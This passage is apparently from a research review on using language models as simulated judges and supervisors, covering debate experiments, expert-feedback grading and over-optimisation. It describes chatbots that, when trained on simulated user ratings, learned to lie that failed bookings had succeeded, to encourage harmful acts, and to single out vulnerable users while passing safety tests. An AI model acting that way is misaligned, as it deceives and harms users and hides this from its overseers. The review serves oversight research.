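PPO training on the noisy pool's labels raised the win rate by ten points when simulated judges compared the outputs, but not at all when people did. So AlpacaFarm can help a researcher choose PPO, but the researcher then has to rerun it on human labels to get the benefit.

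Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. Noise makes the simulator more realistic for testing methods but makes its labels worse for training. The consistent GPT-4 labels are the better choice for training a model meant for actual use.

Noise can't be the whole explanation, though. The simulator was somewhat noisier than people, which would account for part of the gap, but human labels are noisy too and they trained the best model. The simulator's labels also differed systematically from people's. The majority vote of four simulated annotators disagreed with the majority vote of four people on more than a third of pairs, even though majority voting removes much of the random error. The model trained on human labels was learning what crowdworkers like, which mattered because crowdworkers then judged it.

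These results come from one 7B model responding to short instructions with no follow-up, with 13 crowdworkers judging the responses. The simulated annotators were also much more capable than the model being trained. That is normal in academic research, but a company training the most capable model has no stronger one to simulate its reviewers. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* relies on a similar gap in size, using a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro to supervise 9B Gemma models. The paper argues that results are more likely to carry over to people if the simulated choices are more complex than anything the small models could represent. That is a reasonable argument for a large simulator, but its choices could be that complex and still differ from the ones people would make.

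### Later comparisons with real people

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) repeated half of AlpacaFarm's test on a much larger and more varied group of people. In the study, 530 participants from 52 countries chatted with four versions of Llama and ranked them. The versions were the ordinary model, one trained on preferences pooled from many people, one trained on the same preferences with an adjustment for each person, and one given a description of the user in its prompt. GPT-4o then played each participant and ranked the same four models. All the training used human preferences, so the study tests simulated evaluation but not simulated training.

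The overall ranking again transferred well. Estimates of how strongly people and simulated people preferred each model had a correlation of 0.98 when GPT-4o held its own conversations, and 0.99 when it read the participants' conversations instead. However, a high correlation is easier to reach with only four models, two of them clearly behind. In the closest comparison, personalised training beat pooled training by only about 1.5 points out of 100 in people's ratings, and GPT-4o reversed this order when it read the human conversations. A simulator that detects only large differences may be of limited use to a researcher whose new method is a slight improvement on the old one.

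GPT-4o was poor at predicting individuals' preferences. It identified a participant's favourite model 40% of the time from the participant's own conversations and 32% of the time from simulated ones, compared with 25% for guessing. The favourite implied by participants' own ratings matched their explicit ranking 69% of the time. In the simulated conversations, GPT-4o ranked whichever model came first as best in 45% of trials and whichever came last as best in only 7%. Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, so this bias affected every model about equally and left the overall ranking intact.

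Other errors don't cancel out as completely. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested two methods for learning a user's style from their edits. GPT-4o summarised a Wikipedia article, and a user revised the summary for an audience such as young children or busy managers. One method included the user's last five revisions in the next prompt, while the other had GPT-4o keep a running list of the user's preferences. The better a method worked, the less the user should have needed to change.

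When GPT-4o also played the user, including past revisions and keeping a running list both beat a version with no memory after one revision, then stopped improving. With people, including past revisions produced no significant improvement over ten summaries. The running list appeared to help, but everyone in that group seemed to be just deleting sentences, and Gröner and Chiou suspect slow loading times had driven away the more careful participants. They concluded that neither method was worth using.

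That conclusion is stronger than the data support. After exclusions, only 30 people remained, in groups of 8 to 13, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The difference in how people and GPT-4o edited is better supported. For the children's version, GPT-4o's revised summaries averaged 157 tokens (words or pieces of words) and people's averaged 88. Gröner and Chiou describe the simulated styles as more extreme and more consistent than human ones, which makes them easier to learn. It probably also helped that the model was learning from edits made by another copy of itself.

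The single GPT-4 annotator in AlpacaFarm caused the same problem. Unusually consistent feedback is easier to learn from, so it makes training methods look better, especially those that benefit most from the extra consistency.

Some projects check only whether the simulated labels match human ones. In *RLHS* (2025), people and Llama 3.1 70B each talked to chatbots from two shops, decided whether to buy anything, and chose the shop they preferred. Across ten scenarios with 30 people each, the model's preference matched the human majority every time. This is encouraging, but a model with a true agreement rate of only 74% would also match all ten about one time in 20. Using majority votes also removes the disagreement that turned out to matter in AlpacaFarm.

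### A stronger model in place of a scarce expert

Some tasks, such as safety research, need reviewers with rare expertise, who are harder to find than crowdworkers. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) asked how to train a model when an expert can judge its work well but only has time to judge a small part of it. They used a stronger Claude model as the expert, in a version of sandwiching with no human participants.

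The experiment had two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for an AI alignment project and planned the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The stories and plans were each about 1,000 words long. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each one, then scored it from 0 to 100.

A second copy of the weaker model acted as the everyday grader. Left to itself, it was a poor substitute for the expert, and training against its scores soon led to over-optimisation. Ye and Benton therefore kept correcting it with fresh expert feedback. The version that corrects the grader through its prompt works like this:

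1. The model in training writes a new batch of stories or plans, and the expert critiques and scores them.
2. A strong language model compares ten of these critiques with the grader's own and writes a rubric to bring the grader closer to the expert.
3. The researchers repeat step 2 to get 10 or 20 rubrics, then keep the three that best reproduce the expert's scores on other samples.
4. The model trains for 50 steps against the grader's scores, using those three rubrics.
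5. The expert scores about 100 new outputs. If the scores have held up, training continues from step 4. If they have clearly fallen, the process returns to step 1.

The expert spent most of their time choosing between rubrics and checking for over-optimisation, and very little on the ten examples that each rubric used.

The other version fine-tunes the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. It starts with a large batch of expert feedback and adds a smaller batch every few hundred training steps. The first batch has to be large because fine-tuning on a small one made Qwen's grading worse than it had been with no feedback.

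### How much expert time did it save?

Ye and Benton report their results as the performance gap recovered, a measure from earlier research on weak supervisors. If S₀ is the model's score before training, S its score after training with limited feedback, and S_max the score it reaches when the expert grades everything, then

performance gap recovered = (S − S₀) / (S_max − S₀)

S_max comes from training directly on the expert's scores, on the order of 100,000 of them, which raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. A story-writing run that gained 31 points would therefore have recovered about 80% of the gap.

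| How the grader learned | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, smaller batches | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, larger batches | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

For research plans, the rubrics were no better than leaving the grader unchanged and stopping training when the expert's scores started to drop. Fine-tuning worked much better on both tasks.

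The written critiques were important. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned a grader on the same number of samples with only the scores, the model over-optimised within 200 steps after every correction. A grader trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both. That would be convenient for human experts, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a plan than to decide whether it should score 61 or 64. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* describes an earlier method that also trained models on written comments, but those comments came from people.

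Repeated correction also helped. Ye and Benton retrained Qwen from scratch with each of the graders from different rounds. Training with the second- or third-round grader recovered the full gap, but training with the first-round grader, which had learned only from the untrained model's stories, did not.

A rough calculation shows why a grader goes out of date. Let A be an output's score from the grader minus the average for outputs from the same prompt, and let R be the expert's score. If each training step makes outputs more or less likely in proportion to A, the expected change in the expert's score is approximately

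ΔR ≈ η × average of (R × A)

where η is the size of the step. This is positive whenever the grader and the expert tend to prefer the same outputs. But the average is over what the model writes now, and training changes what it writes. As training went on, the grader's agreement with the expert declined. The formula was also too optimistic, and often predicted an improvement when the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that this is because problems such as incoherence and excessive length can appear very suddenly.

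### What would change with human experts?

Ye and Benton use the same expert, Opus, to give feedback and to judge whether the training worked. Recovering 100% of the gap means that Opus rates the result as highly as the output of a model trained directly on its scores. If Opus overrates a certain kind of story, a model that learned to exploit this would count as a success. The researchers stopped the direct training when the outputs became too repetitive, but no one checked whether human readers liked the stories better at that point than before.

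Opus is also a fairly consistent expert. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Human experts may vary more, and two of them may want different things from a story. AlpacaFarm suggests that noisier feedback would make the grader worse and cause over-optimisation sooner. The expert would then have to check more often, so the method would save less.

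The Haiku result may also overstate how well the method works because Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are both Claude models, and Haiku might learn Opus's judgement more easily than a person's. Even without correction, Haiku's grading recovered 39% of the gap, against 8% for Qwen. But Haiku is also a more capable model and worked on a different task, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from its similarity to Opus.

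The tenfold reduction in samples starts from more critiques than any human expert would write. The smallest fine-tuning set-up used 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 more at each update. If a person needed half an hour to assess a 1,000-word research plan properly, the first 4,500 critiques would take 2,250 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Unlike Opus, the person would also get tired, and their last critiques would probably be shorter and less careful than their first.

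The comparisons between methods seem more likely to hold for human feedback than the exact savings, given AlpacaFarm's results. Written critiques would probably still be useful if a person wrote them. But Ye and Benton tested only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and they note that identical set-ups could give noticeably different results.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) includes a human check on a similar task. Machine learning experts compared research plans from a model trained to write them with plans from the original model, and preferred the trained model's in 70% of their judgements. The experts often gave credit when a plan met a requirement imperfectly, whereas Ye and Benton prompt Opus to be suspicious of a plan's claims. A comparison like this could establish whether people also find the improvement that Ye and Benton measured with Opus.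 Measuring how much expert time their method saves would also require human experts to write the critiques.

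## Can language models replace human judges in experiments on overseeing stronger AI?

Ye and Benton could use Opus as their expert because it was better at the task than the models in training. Scalable oversight deals with the opposite case, where the supervisor is weaker than the system it supervises. One of the best-known proposals is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei put forward in 2018. Two copies of a strong AI system argue for opposing answers, each attacks the other's case, and a weaker judge picks the winner. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so systems trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth.

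In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate what the United States did about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One correctly argued that the country banned them, and cited Concorde. The other argued that the government funded some research and then gave up, and that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who had never heard of Concorde would have to choose between two debaters who both sounded confident.

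Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions it before deciding. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. This setup imitates a bad case of ordinary human feedback, where the reviewer hears one side and can't tell whether it is right. Researchers also commonly compare debate with having the judge decide without help.

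The judge would presumably be a person in real use, but in most experiments it is a weak language model, partly because models are cheaper and faster. The gap between a weak model and a strong one also stands in for the gap between people and a future AI more capable than them. Replacing the person with a weak model only works if the model responds to arguments roughly as a person would.

### Weak models as judges

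*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) was the largest early test. It used 128 questions from each of nine datasets and about five million calls to language models, a scale that would have been impractical with human judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. All of these models are now several generations old.

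Debate beat consultancy on all nine datasets. The comparison with unaided judges was less clear:

- On three datasets, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B.
- On five text datasets, covering subjects such as mathematics and logic, there was no hidden article. Debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B worse. It also made Gemini 1.5 Pro worse when it judged copies of itself.
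- On the last dataset, which included images, debate made no clear difference.

On the datasets with an article, judges did best of all when the researchers simply gave them the article.

Kenton and colleagues note that consultancy is an easy method to beat because the consultant often has to defend a wrong answer, so they also looked at cases where the AI system argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In these cases, a consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the system, judges did slightly worse if the system had chosen the right answer but much better if it had chosen a wrong one. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile for training, since rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

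The researchers suspected that models were unfamiliar with judging debates because they had mostly learned to answer questions directly. They suggested fine-tuning judges for the task and called for studies with human judges for comparison. They saw people's ability to follow and accurately judge a superhuman system's arguments as a key uncertainty.

### When both kinds of judge read the same kind of debate

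*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had already made one such comparison, using questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. A tool marked quotations as verified if they appeared in the story. The researchers trained 30 people as human judges over several weeks and kept the 21 who agreed best with the others and explained their decisions well.

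| Help given | People | Model judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% | 24 points |
| Debate | 88% | 76% | 12 points |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points over unaided judging, for both human and model judges. Consultancy raised it by 18 points for humans but only 6 for models, so debate's lead over consultancy was 10 points with human judges and 22 with models. An experiment using only model judges would have correctly ranked debate above consultancy, but would have estimated its lead at more than twice the figure for human judges.

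### Persona judges that beat the people they imitate

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject people feel more strongly about than the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views and half who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, for example about cloth masks or the risks in pregnancy, before and after hearing from one or two copies of GPT-4o, which could cite both reliable and unreliable web sources.

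Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with a gain of about seven points in each belief group. Consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Some of debate's advantage may come from the choice of participants, because the researchers picked the 51 debate judges from people who had already done the consultancy sessions, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and argued their reasoning well.

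Rahman and colleagues then had models judge the same claims. They gave some of the models a persona prompt containing a real participant's age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, known to the debaters | 78.5% |

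Plain GPT-4o looks like an almost perfect substitute for these people, but equal accuracy doesn't mean that it made the same mistakes. The researchers also measured how often GPT-4o and a person gave the same verdict on the same claim:

| Agreement with people | All | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, no persona | 52.2% | 53.7% | 50.7% |
| Consultancy, persona | 64.7% | 67.4% | 62.0% |
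| Debate, no persona | 67.9% | 65.5% | 70.4% |
| Debate, persona | 66.1% | 67.2% | 64.8% |

The paper compares these figures with 50%, which is too low a bar for two judges who are usually right. On a true-or-false claim, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If their mistakes were unrelated, people and plain GPT-4o would agree 58% of the time after a debate. They actually agreed 67.9% of the time, about 10 points more. For the persona judges, the expected agreement with people was 61% and the observed agreement was 66.1%, only about 5 points more. After debates, the personas therefore made GPT-4o more accurate without making it any more like the people they described, though after consultancy they did raise agreement by 12.5 points. Judging how poor these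 figures are would also require knowing the human ceiling.

Rahman and colleagues take the persona judges' 78.5% accuracy after a debate as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced AI. They may be right, but that would mean using them as AI judges, not as stand-ins for people. Their higher accuracy makes them a worse simulation of human judges. Real participants were wrong 29.9% of the time after a debate and the persona judges 21.5%, an error rate more than a quarter lower. Anyone who used these judges to estimate how safe it is to rely on human oversight would get too optimistic an answer.

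### People gained from debate and most models didn't

Carro and colleagues chose topics that few people know much about, such as mirror molecules, exascale computers and images of black holes. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, and had Opus 4.5 argue both sides in three rounds of up to 100 words each. Opus 4.5 had no hidden text or sources to draw on, unlike Khan and Rahman's debaters.

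The study included 507 people across five experiments, but its main result comes from 92 of them, who each read one debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 heard from a consultant instead. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The researchers also gave the debates to models without assigning the models any beliefs. The first two columns below show accuracy, and the other two are calculated from the number of judges who changed their answers.

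| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, main experiment (92) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
| People, three experiments (324) | 48.5% | 58.6% | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 30% | 6% |
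| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 18% | 10% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant, though Claude Sonnet 4's decline was just short of significance. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for human oversight but that its benefits may not extend to weaker AI supervisors.

### Why did the results differ?

The models started with far more knowledge than the people, which left them less room to improve. The last two columns of the table suggest that this explains much of the difference between the two groups. Four of the five models corrected at least about as large a share of their wrong answers as people did, and all five were less likely than the 324 people to abandon a right answer. If people had started at 85% accuracy and changed their minds at the same rates as those 324, they would have lost 16% of their right answers, or about 13.5 points, and corrected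 35% of their wrong ones, or about 5 points. Their accuracy would have fallen to roughly 77%, which is lower than Claude Sonnet 4's.

This calculation is rough. People who know a subject well probably hold on to their right answers more firmly, and the questions that a knowledgeable model gets wrong may be unusually hard. Each model also had only 14 to 30 wrong answers to correct. Still, the figures don't show that most of these models are worse than people at learning from a debate. Only Claude Sonnet 4 looks worse, since it corrected just 5 of its 28 wrong answers.

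The small open models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B had room to improve, with starting accuracies between 68% and 74%, but all got worse. Gemma fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Much of the decline was due to position bias. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the debater with the true statement spoke first, and 42.4% when that debater spoke second.

The human result may also have been a fluke. The 92 people in the main experiment started below the 50% expected from guessing, while other groups answering the same kind of question started near 50%, so some of their 16-point gain was probably a return to normal. But two other experiments also had people read a debate and answer again before discussing it with anyone. Across all three experiments, 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it, which is very unlikely to be chance. The overall gain was 10 points, which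 is probably a better estimate than 16.

The topics and debaters also clearly matter. GPT-4o, a judge in both of the recent studies, matched people almost exactly on COVID-19 claims but scored 27 points higher than people in Carro's main experiment. In Khan's study, where nobody could know the stories in advance, model judges scored 12 points lower than people. Because the gap varies so widely, no standard correction would convert a model judge's accuracy into a person's. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already have. That fits Khan's results, but the studies also differ in the length of the debates, the debaters' access to sources and the age of the models.

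### Giving the judge a wrong belief

One way to deal with the models' extra knowledge is to tell them what to believe. Carro and colleagues gave each model a general belief about the topic, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The belief was true in half the cases and false in the other half, which roughly matched the mix among the human participants. The prompt told models to rely only on this belief and the debate, and to revise the belief if the debate gave them strong enough reasons.

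The table shows accuracy before and after the debate. The human figures combine the same three experiments as before.

| Judge | Overall | True general belief | False general belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.5% → 58.6% | 64.6% → 70.2% | 28.0% → 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% → 60.1% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% → 60.9% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% → 53.8% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
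| GPT-5.2 | 51.5% → 52.5% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3% → 50.8% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |

In the first column, Gemini 2.5 Pro matches people closely, starting within two points of them and gaining almost exactly as much. The other columns show that it does this by being nearly always right with a true belief and nearly always wrong with a false one. People's answers to specific questions follow their general beliefs much less closely. Before the debate, 67% of people's specific answers fitted their general belief, compared with 87% of the models' answers.

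Models mostly held on to their assigned misconceptions too tightly here, whereas in the earlier experiment with simulated students they dropped them too easily. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 became even less accurate after hearing the true side of the argument. This may be mainly because they were following the prompt, which told them both to answer from the assigned perspective and to update it. Carro and colleagues note that models may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory. The researchers also tried adding demographic details and directly altering the small models' internal activations, but debate did not significantly help any small model under any of these methods.

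Belief prompts alone probably can't solve the problem. They can lower a model's accuracy to the human level, but a real person with a false belief also has doubts, half-remembered facts and some sense of what sounds plausible, and the prompt supplies none of these.

### Several judges instead of one

A panel might be harder to fool than a single judge, and panels of models are cheap to assemble. Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate, sorted them into groups of three after the fact, and counted each group's majority vote as its answer. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident members raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. In a separate experiment, 127 people discussed the debate in small groups for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but they became more confident.

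Voting improved accuracy much less for models. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.5% to 53.8%, which could be chance, and panels of seven were not significantly better. But the design made a large improvement unlikely, because the researchers gave most of the judges on each panel the same general belief, which was false in half of the panels, and the models rarely abandoned it. After the debate, panels with a true majority belief were right 95.5% of the time, and panels with a false one were right 12.1% of the time. Half of the human groups also had a false majority belief, but their members' answers depended much less on the majority beliefs.

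The effect of discussion depended on the panel's makeup. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When panels of seven combined several models with different demographic personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Copies of one model tended to side with the majority whether or not it was right. It's unclear whether the mixed panels did better because of the different models or the different personas, since the researchers varied both together.

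### What makes debate useful to a weak judge?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines why debate helps some model judges and not others. In its version of debate, a strong model writes a program or solves a logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, accepts or disputes the answer and gives reasons. A weaker model then marks the answer right or wrong. The paper compares this with a form of consultancy in which the first model defends its own answer without a critic, so no model has to argue for an answer it considers wrong.

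The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers so that a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had checked the answer.

| Strong model / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
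| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's opinion. The researchers acknowledge that this explanation is plausible but that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt.

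Elasky and colleagues' shorter account of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes a program that was supposed to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible s is 2n − 1, but the program rejected requests only when s was too small by a different test based on n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, found nothing wrong and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a case that would fail, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

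In another case, the critic correctly said that a program failed when n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed the objection without checking it. It replied with a table of checks that included a special rule for n = 0, which the program did not contain.

Elasky and colleagues used no human judges, and their explanation suggests that it would be risky to assume the same gains for people. Wen and colleagues' human reviewers mostly ran a couple of simple tests on each program, while Opus 4.5 checked every time. Using Opus 4.5 as the judge could therefore make a critic look more useful than it would be to a reviewer in a hurry. To predict a critic's effect on people, a simulated judge would have to match how often they check as well as how often they are right.

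### Training a judge to be more like a person

Prompts have had limited success, so an obvious alternative is training. After their 2024 study, Kenton's team began work on training model judges to be better proxies for human ones. They wanted to speed up research, and still expected to use people when aligning a model in practice.

Fine-tuning a model to predict human verdicts is different from fine-tuning it to judge debates well, and it requires a large collection of human verdicts, including many wrong ones. Khan and colleagues gathered 6,476, which would be a reasonable start, but they came from a small group of practised judges and concerned a single kind of question. A model trained on them might not predict how an untrained person would respond to a debate about COVID-19. Its predictions might also become less accurate as debaters learn new ways to persuade.

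### Findings that hold for people and models

Debate's advantage over consultancy has the most support. It appeared with both human and model judges in Khan and Rahman's studies, and with model judges in Kenton's. Carro's results fit less well, because people improved with debate but not with consultancy, while Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy with both and ended at about the same accuracy in each. Even where the advantage is clear, part of it comes from how badly judges do in consultancy, where they hear from a single adviser who is wrong half the time.

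Human and model judges also both benefit from debate when the debaters can quote material that the judge can't see. There is much less evidence about debates without hidden material. Of these studies, only Carro's tested such debates with people, and its model judges gave mixed results, as Kenton's had.

Longer exchanges seem to add little. Khan's human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. Kenton's model judges did about as well with one round as with three, and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in Elasky's experiments. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a model judge did almost as well after reading two advocates who never saw each other's arguments as it did after reading a debate. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra round helped when models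 trained against a deliberately weakened judge.

Human and model judges differ most in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. When Khan's human judges were at least 75% confident after a debate, they were right 94% of the time. In Carro's study, keeping only the human verdicts with a confidence of 75 or more raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. But when models had a false belief, they were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. If a developer used simulated judges like these to test a system that sends a judge's least confident verdicts to an expert, the expert would see many verdicts that were already right, while the confident mistakes would go unchecked.

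## What happens when a model is trained to please a simulated supervisor?

In most of those debate experiments, nothing depended on the judge's verdict. If a developer uses such verdicts to train a model, the judge's mistakes matter more, because training also favours answers that the judge mistakenly scores highly.

### Picking the best of 100 answers

The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. Suppose a simulated supervisor picks the best of 100 answers. Let the score be

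S = A + E

where A is how much people would actually approve of the answer and E is the simulator's error. Suppose both are normally distributed around zero and independent of each other, with a variance of 1 for A and 0.5 for E. The score then has a variance of 1.5, or a standard deviation of 1.22. On average, the highest of 100 normal draws is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 3.07.

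True approval supplies 1 of the 1.5 units of variance, so on average it accounts for two-thirds of how far a high score is above average. The winner's true approval is therefore 2.05 above average, and the other 1.02 is error. The simulator overrates the winner, even though it has no bias across all 100 answers, because an overrated answer is more likely to win.

Choosing by true approval would gain 2.51, so selecting by the simulator's score still achieves about 82% of the possible improvement. With 1,000 answers, the winning score rises to 3.97, of which 2.65 is real. The error grows too, but under these assumptions more selection never makes the result worse, so the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured must come from something this example leaves out.

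One candidate is heavy-tailed error, which is usually small but occasionally enormous. Suppose one answer in 100 happens to hit a blind spot that adds 10 points to its score, whatever its quality. With ten answers, usually none does, and the average real gain is 1.14. With 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one does; such an answer then wins, and the average real gain drops to 0.89. If errors have no upper limit and huge ones are much more common than superb answers, the real gain eventually shrinks towards zero as the number of answers grows.

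*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found that selection can raise accuracy on one task and lower it on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote solutions and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged them. On ARC-AGI, which consists of pattern puzzles, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, which consists of programming problems, it raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. The main experiments used only 28 questions across three kinds of task, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

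Training can do more damage than selection because it changes what the model writes. An answer that exploits a blind spot in the supervisor might at first appear only once in 10,000 answers. If each round of training doubled its odds, it would make up more than half of all answers after 14 rounds. By then the supervisor's errors are no longer independent of the model's answers, because training has been steering the model towards answers the supervisor misjudges.

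### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how harmful it can be to train a model to please simulated users. They had Llama 3 8B, a small chatbot with safety training, talk to simulated users who rated its replies. They then trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and repeated the process. In three of the four settings another copy of Llama 3 8B played the users, and in the fourth GPT-4o mini supplied the ratings.

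The chatbot behaved well at first in nearly all the settings, but within a few rounds it was doing the following:

- When users wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, it encouraged them.
- When a ticket-booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded or tried to put them off booking.
- When users were unsure about doing something harmful, it left out the dangers, and more of them went ahead.
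- When users asked political questions, it agreed with their views, however extreme.

In these runs, every simulated user could be led to reward bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for people discussing personal problems. So the researchers repeated the personal-problems setting with a mix of users. They described some as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and had these users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and behave properly with everyone else. It did this without needing to be told that these users were gullible.

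It may seem odd that 2% of users could have so much influence. If R₁ is the average rating from ordinary users and R₂ the average from vulnerable ones, training tries to raise

0.98 R₁ + 0.02 R₂

The chatbot's replies can depend on what users reveal about themselves, so training can raise the second term without lowering the first. If the chatbot had to treat everyone alike, the first term would dominate.

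This also makes the problem hard to detect. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

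Running this experiment with real people would have meant giving someone with an addiction a chatbot that got better at encouraging the addiction with every round. Williams and colleagues cite the ethical problems, and the cost of repeatedly deploying the chatbot and collecting ratings, as reasons to use simulated users. Simulation was the right choice, but the researchers had to write the users' vulnerability themselves.

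The experiment shows that if some users reward harmful replies and can be recognized from what they write, fairly ordinary training can teach a model to identify them. It doesn't show how many real users are like this, how consistently they would reward such replies, or whether the signs would be as clear as in profiles written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Real users might also regret the advice later, or stop using the chatbot without rating it. The researchers answer that a very small minority would be enough, which is reasonable given the 2% result, but someone would still have to show that this minority exists.

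In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users reported that it flattered them and endorsed dangerous decisions. OpenAI attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is some evidence that real users' ratings can push a chatbot towards flattery, but it doesn't show that the chatbot learns to single out vulnerable people.

### When real reviewers are misled

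Wen and colleagues' study complements the work with simulated reviewers because it used real ones, and it found that RLHF made them accept more wrong answers. The programming half also directly examines what happens when a model trains on a simulated reviewer, in this case the crude reward based on the two easiest tests.

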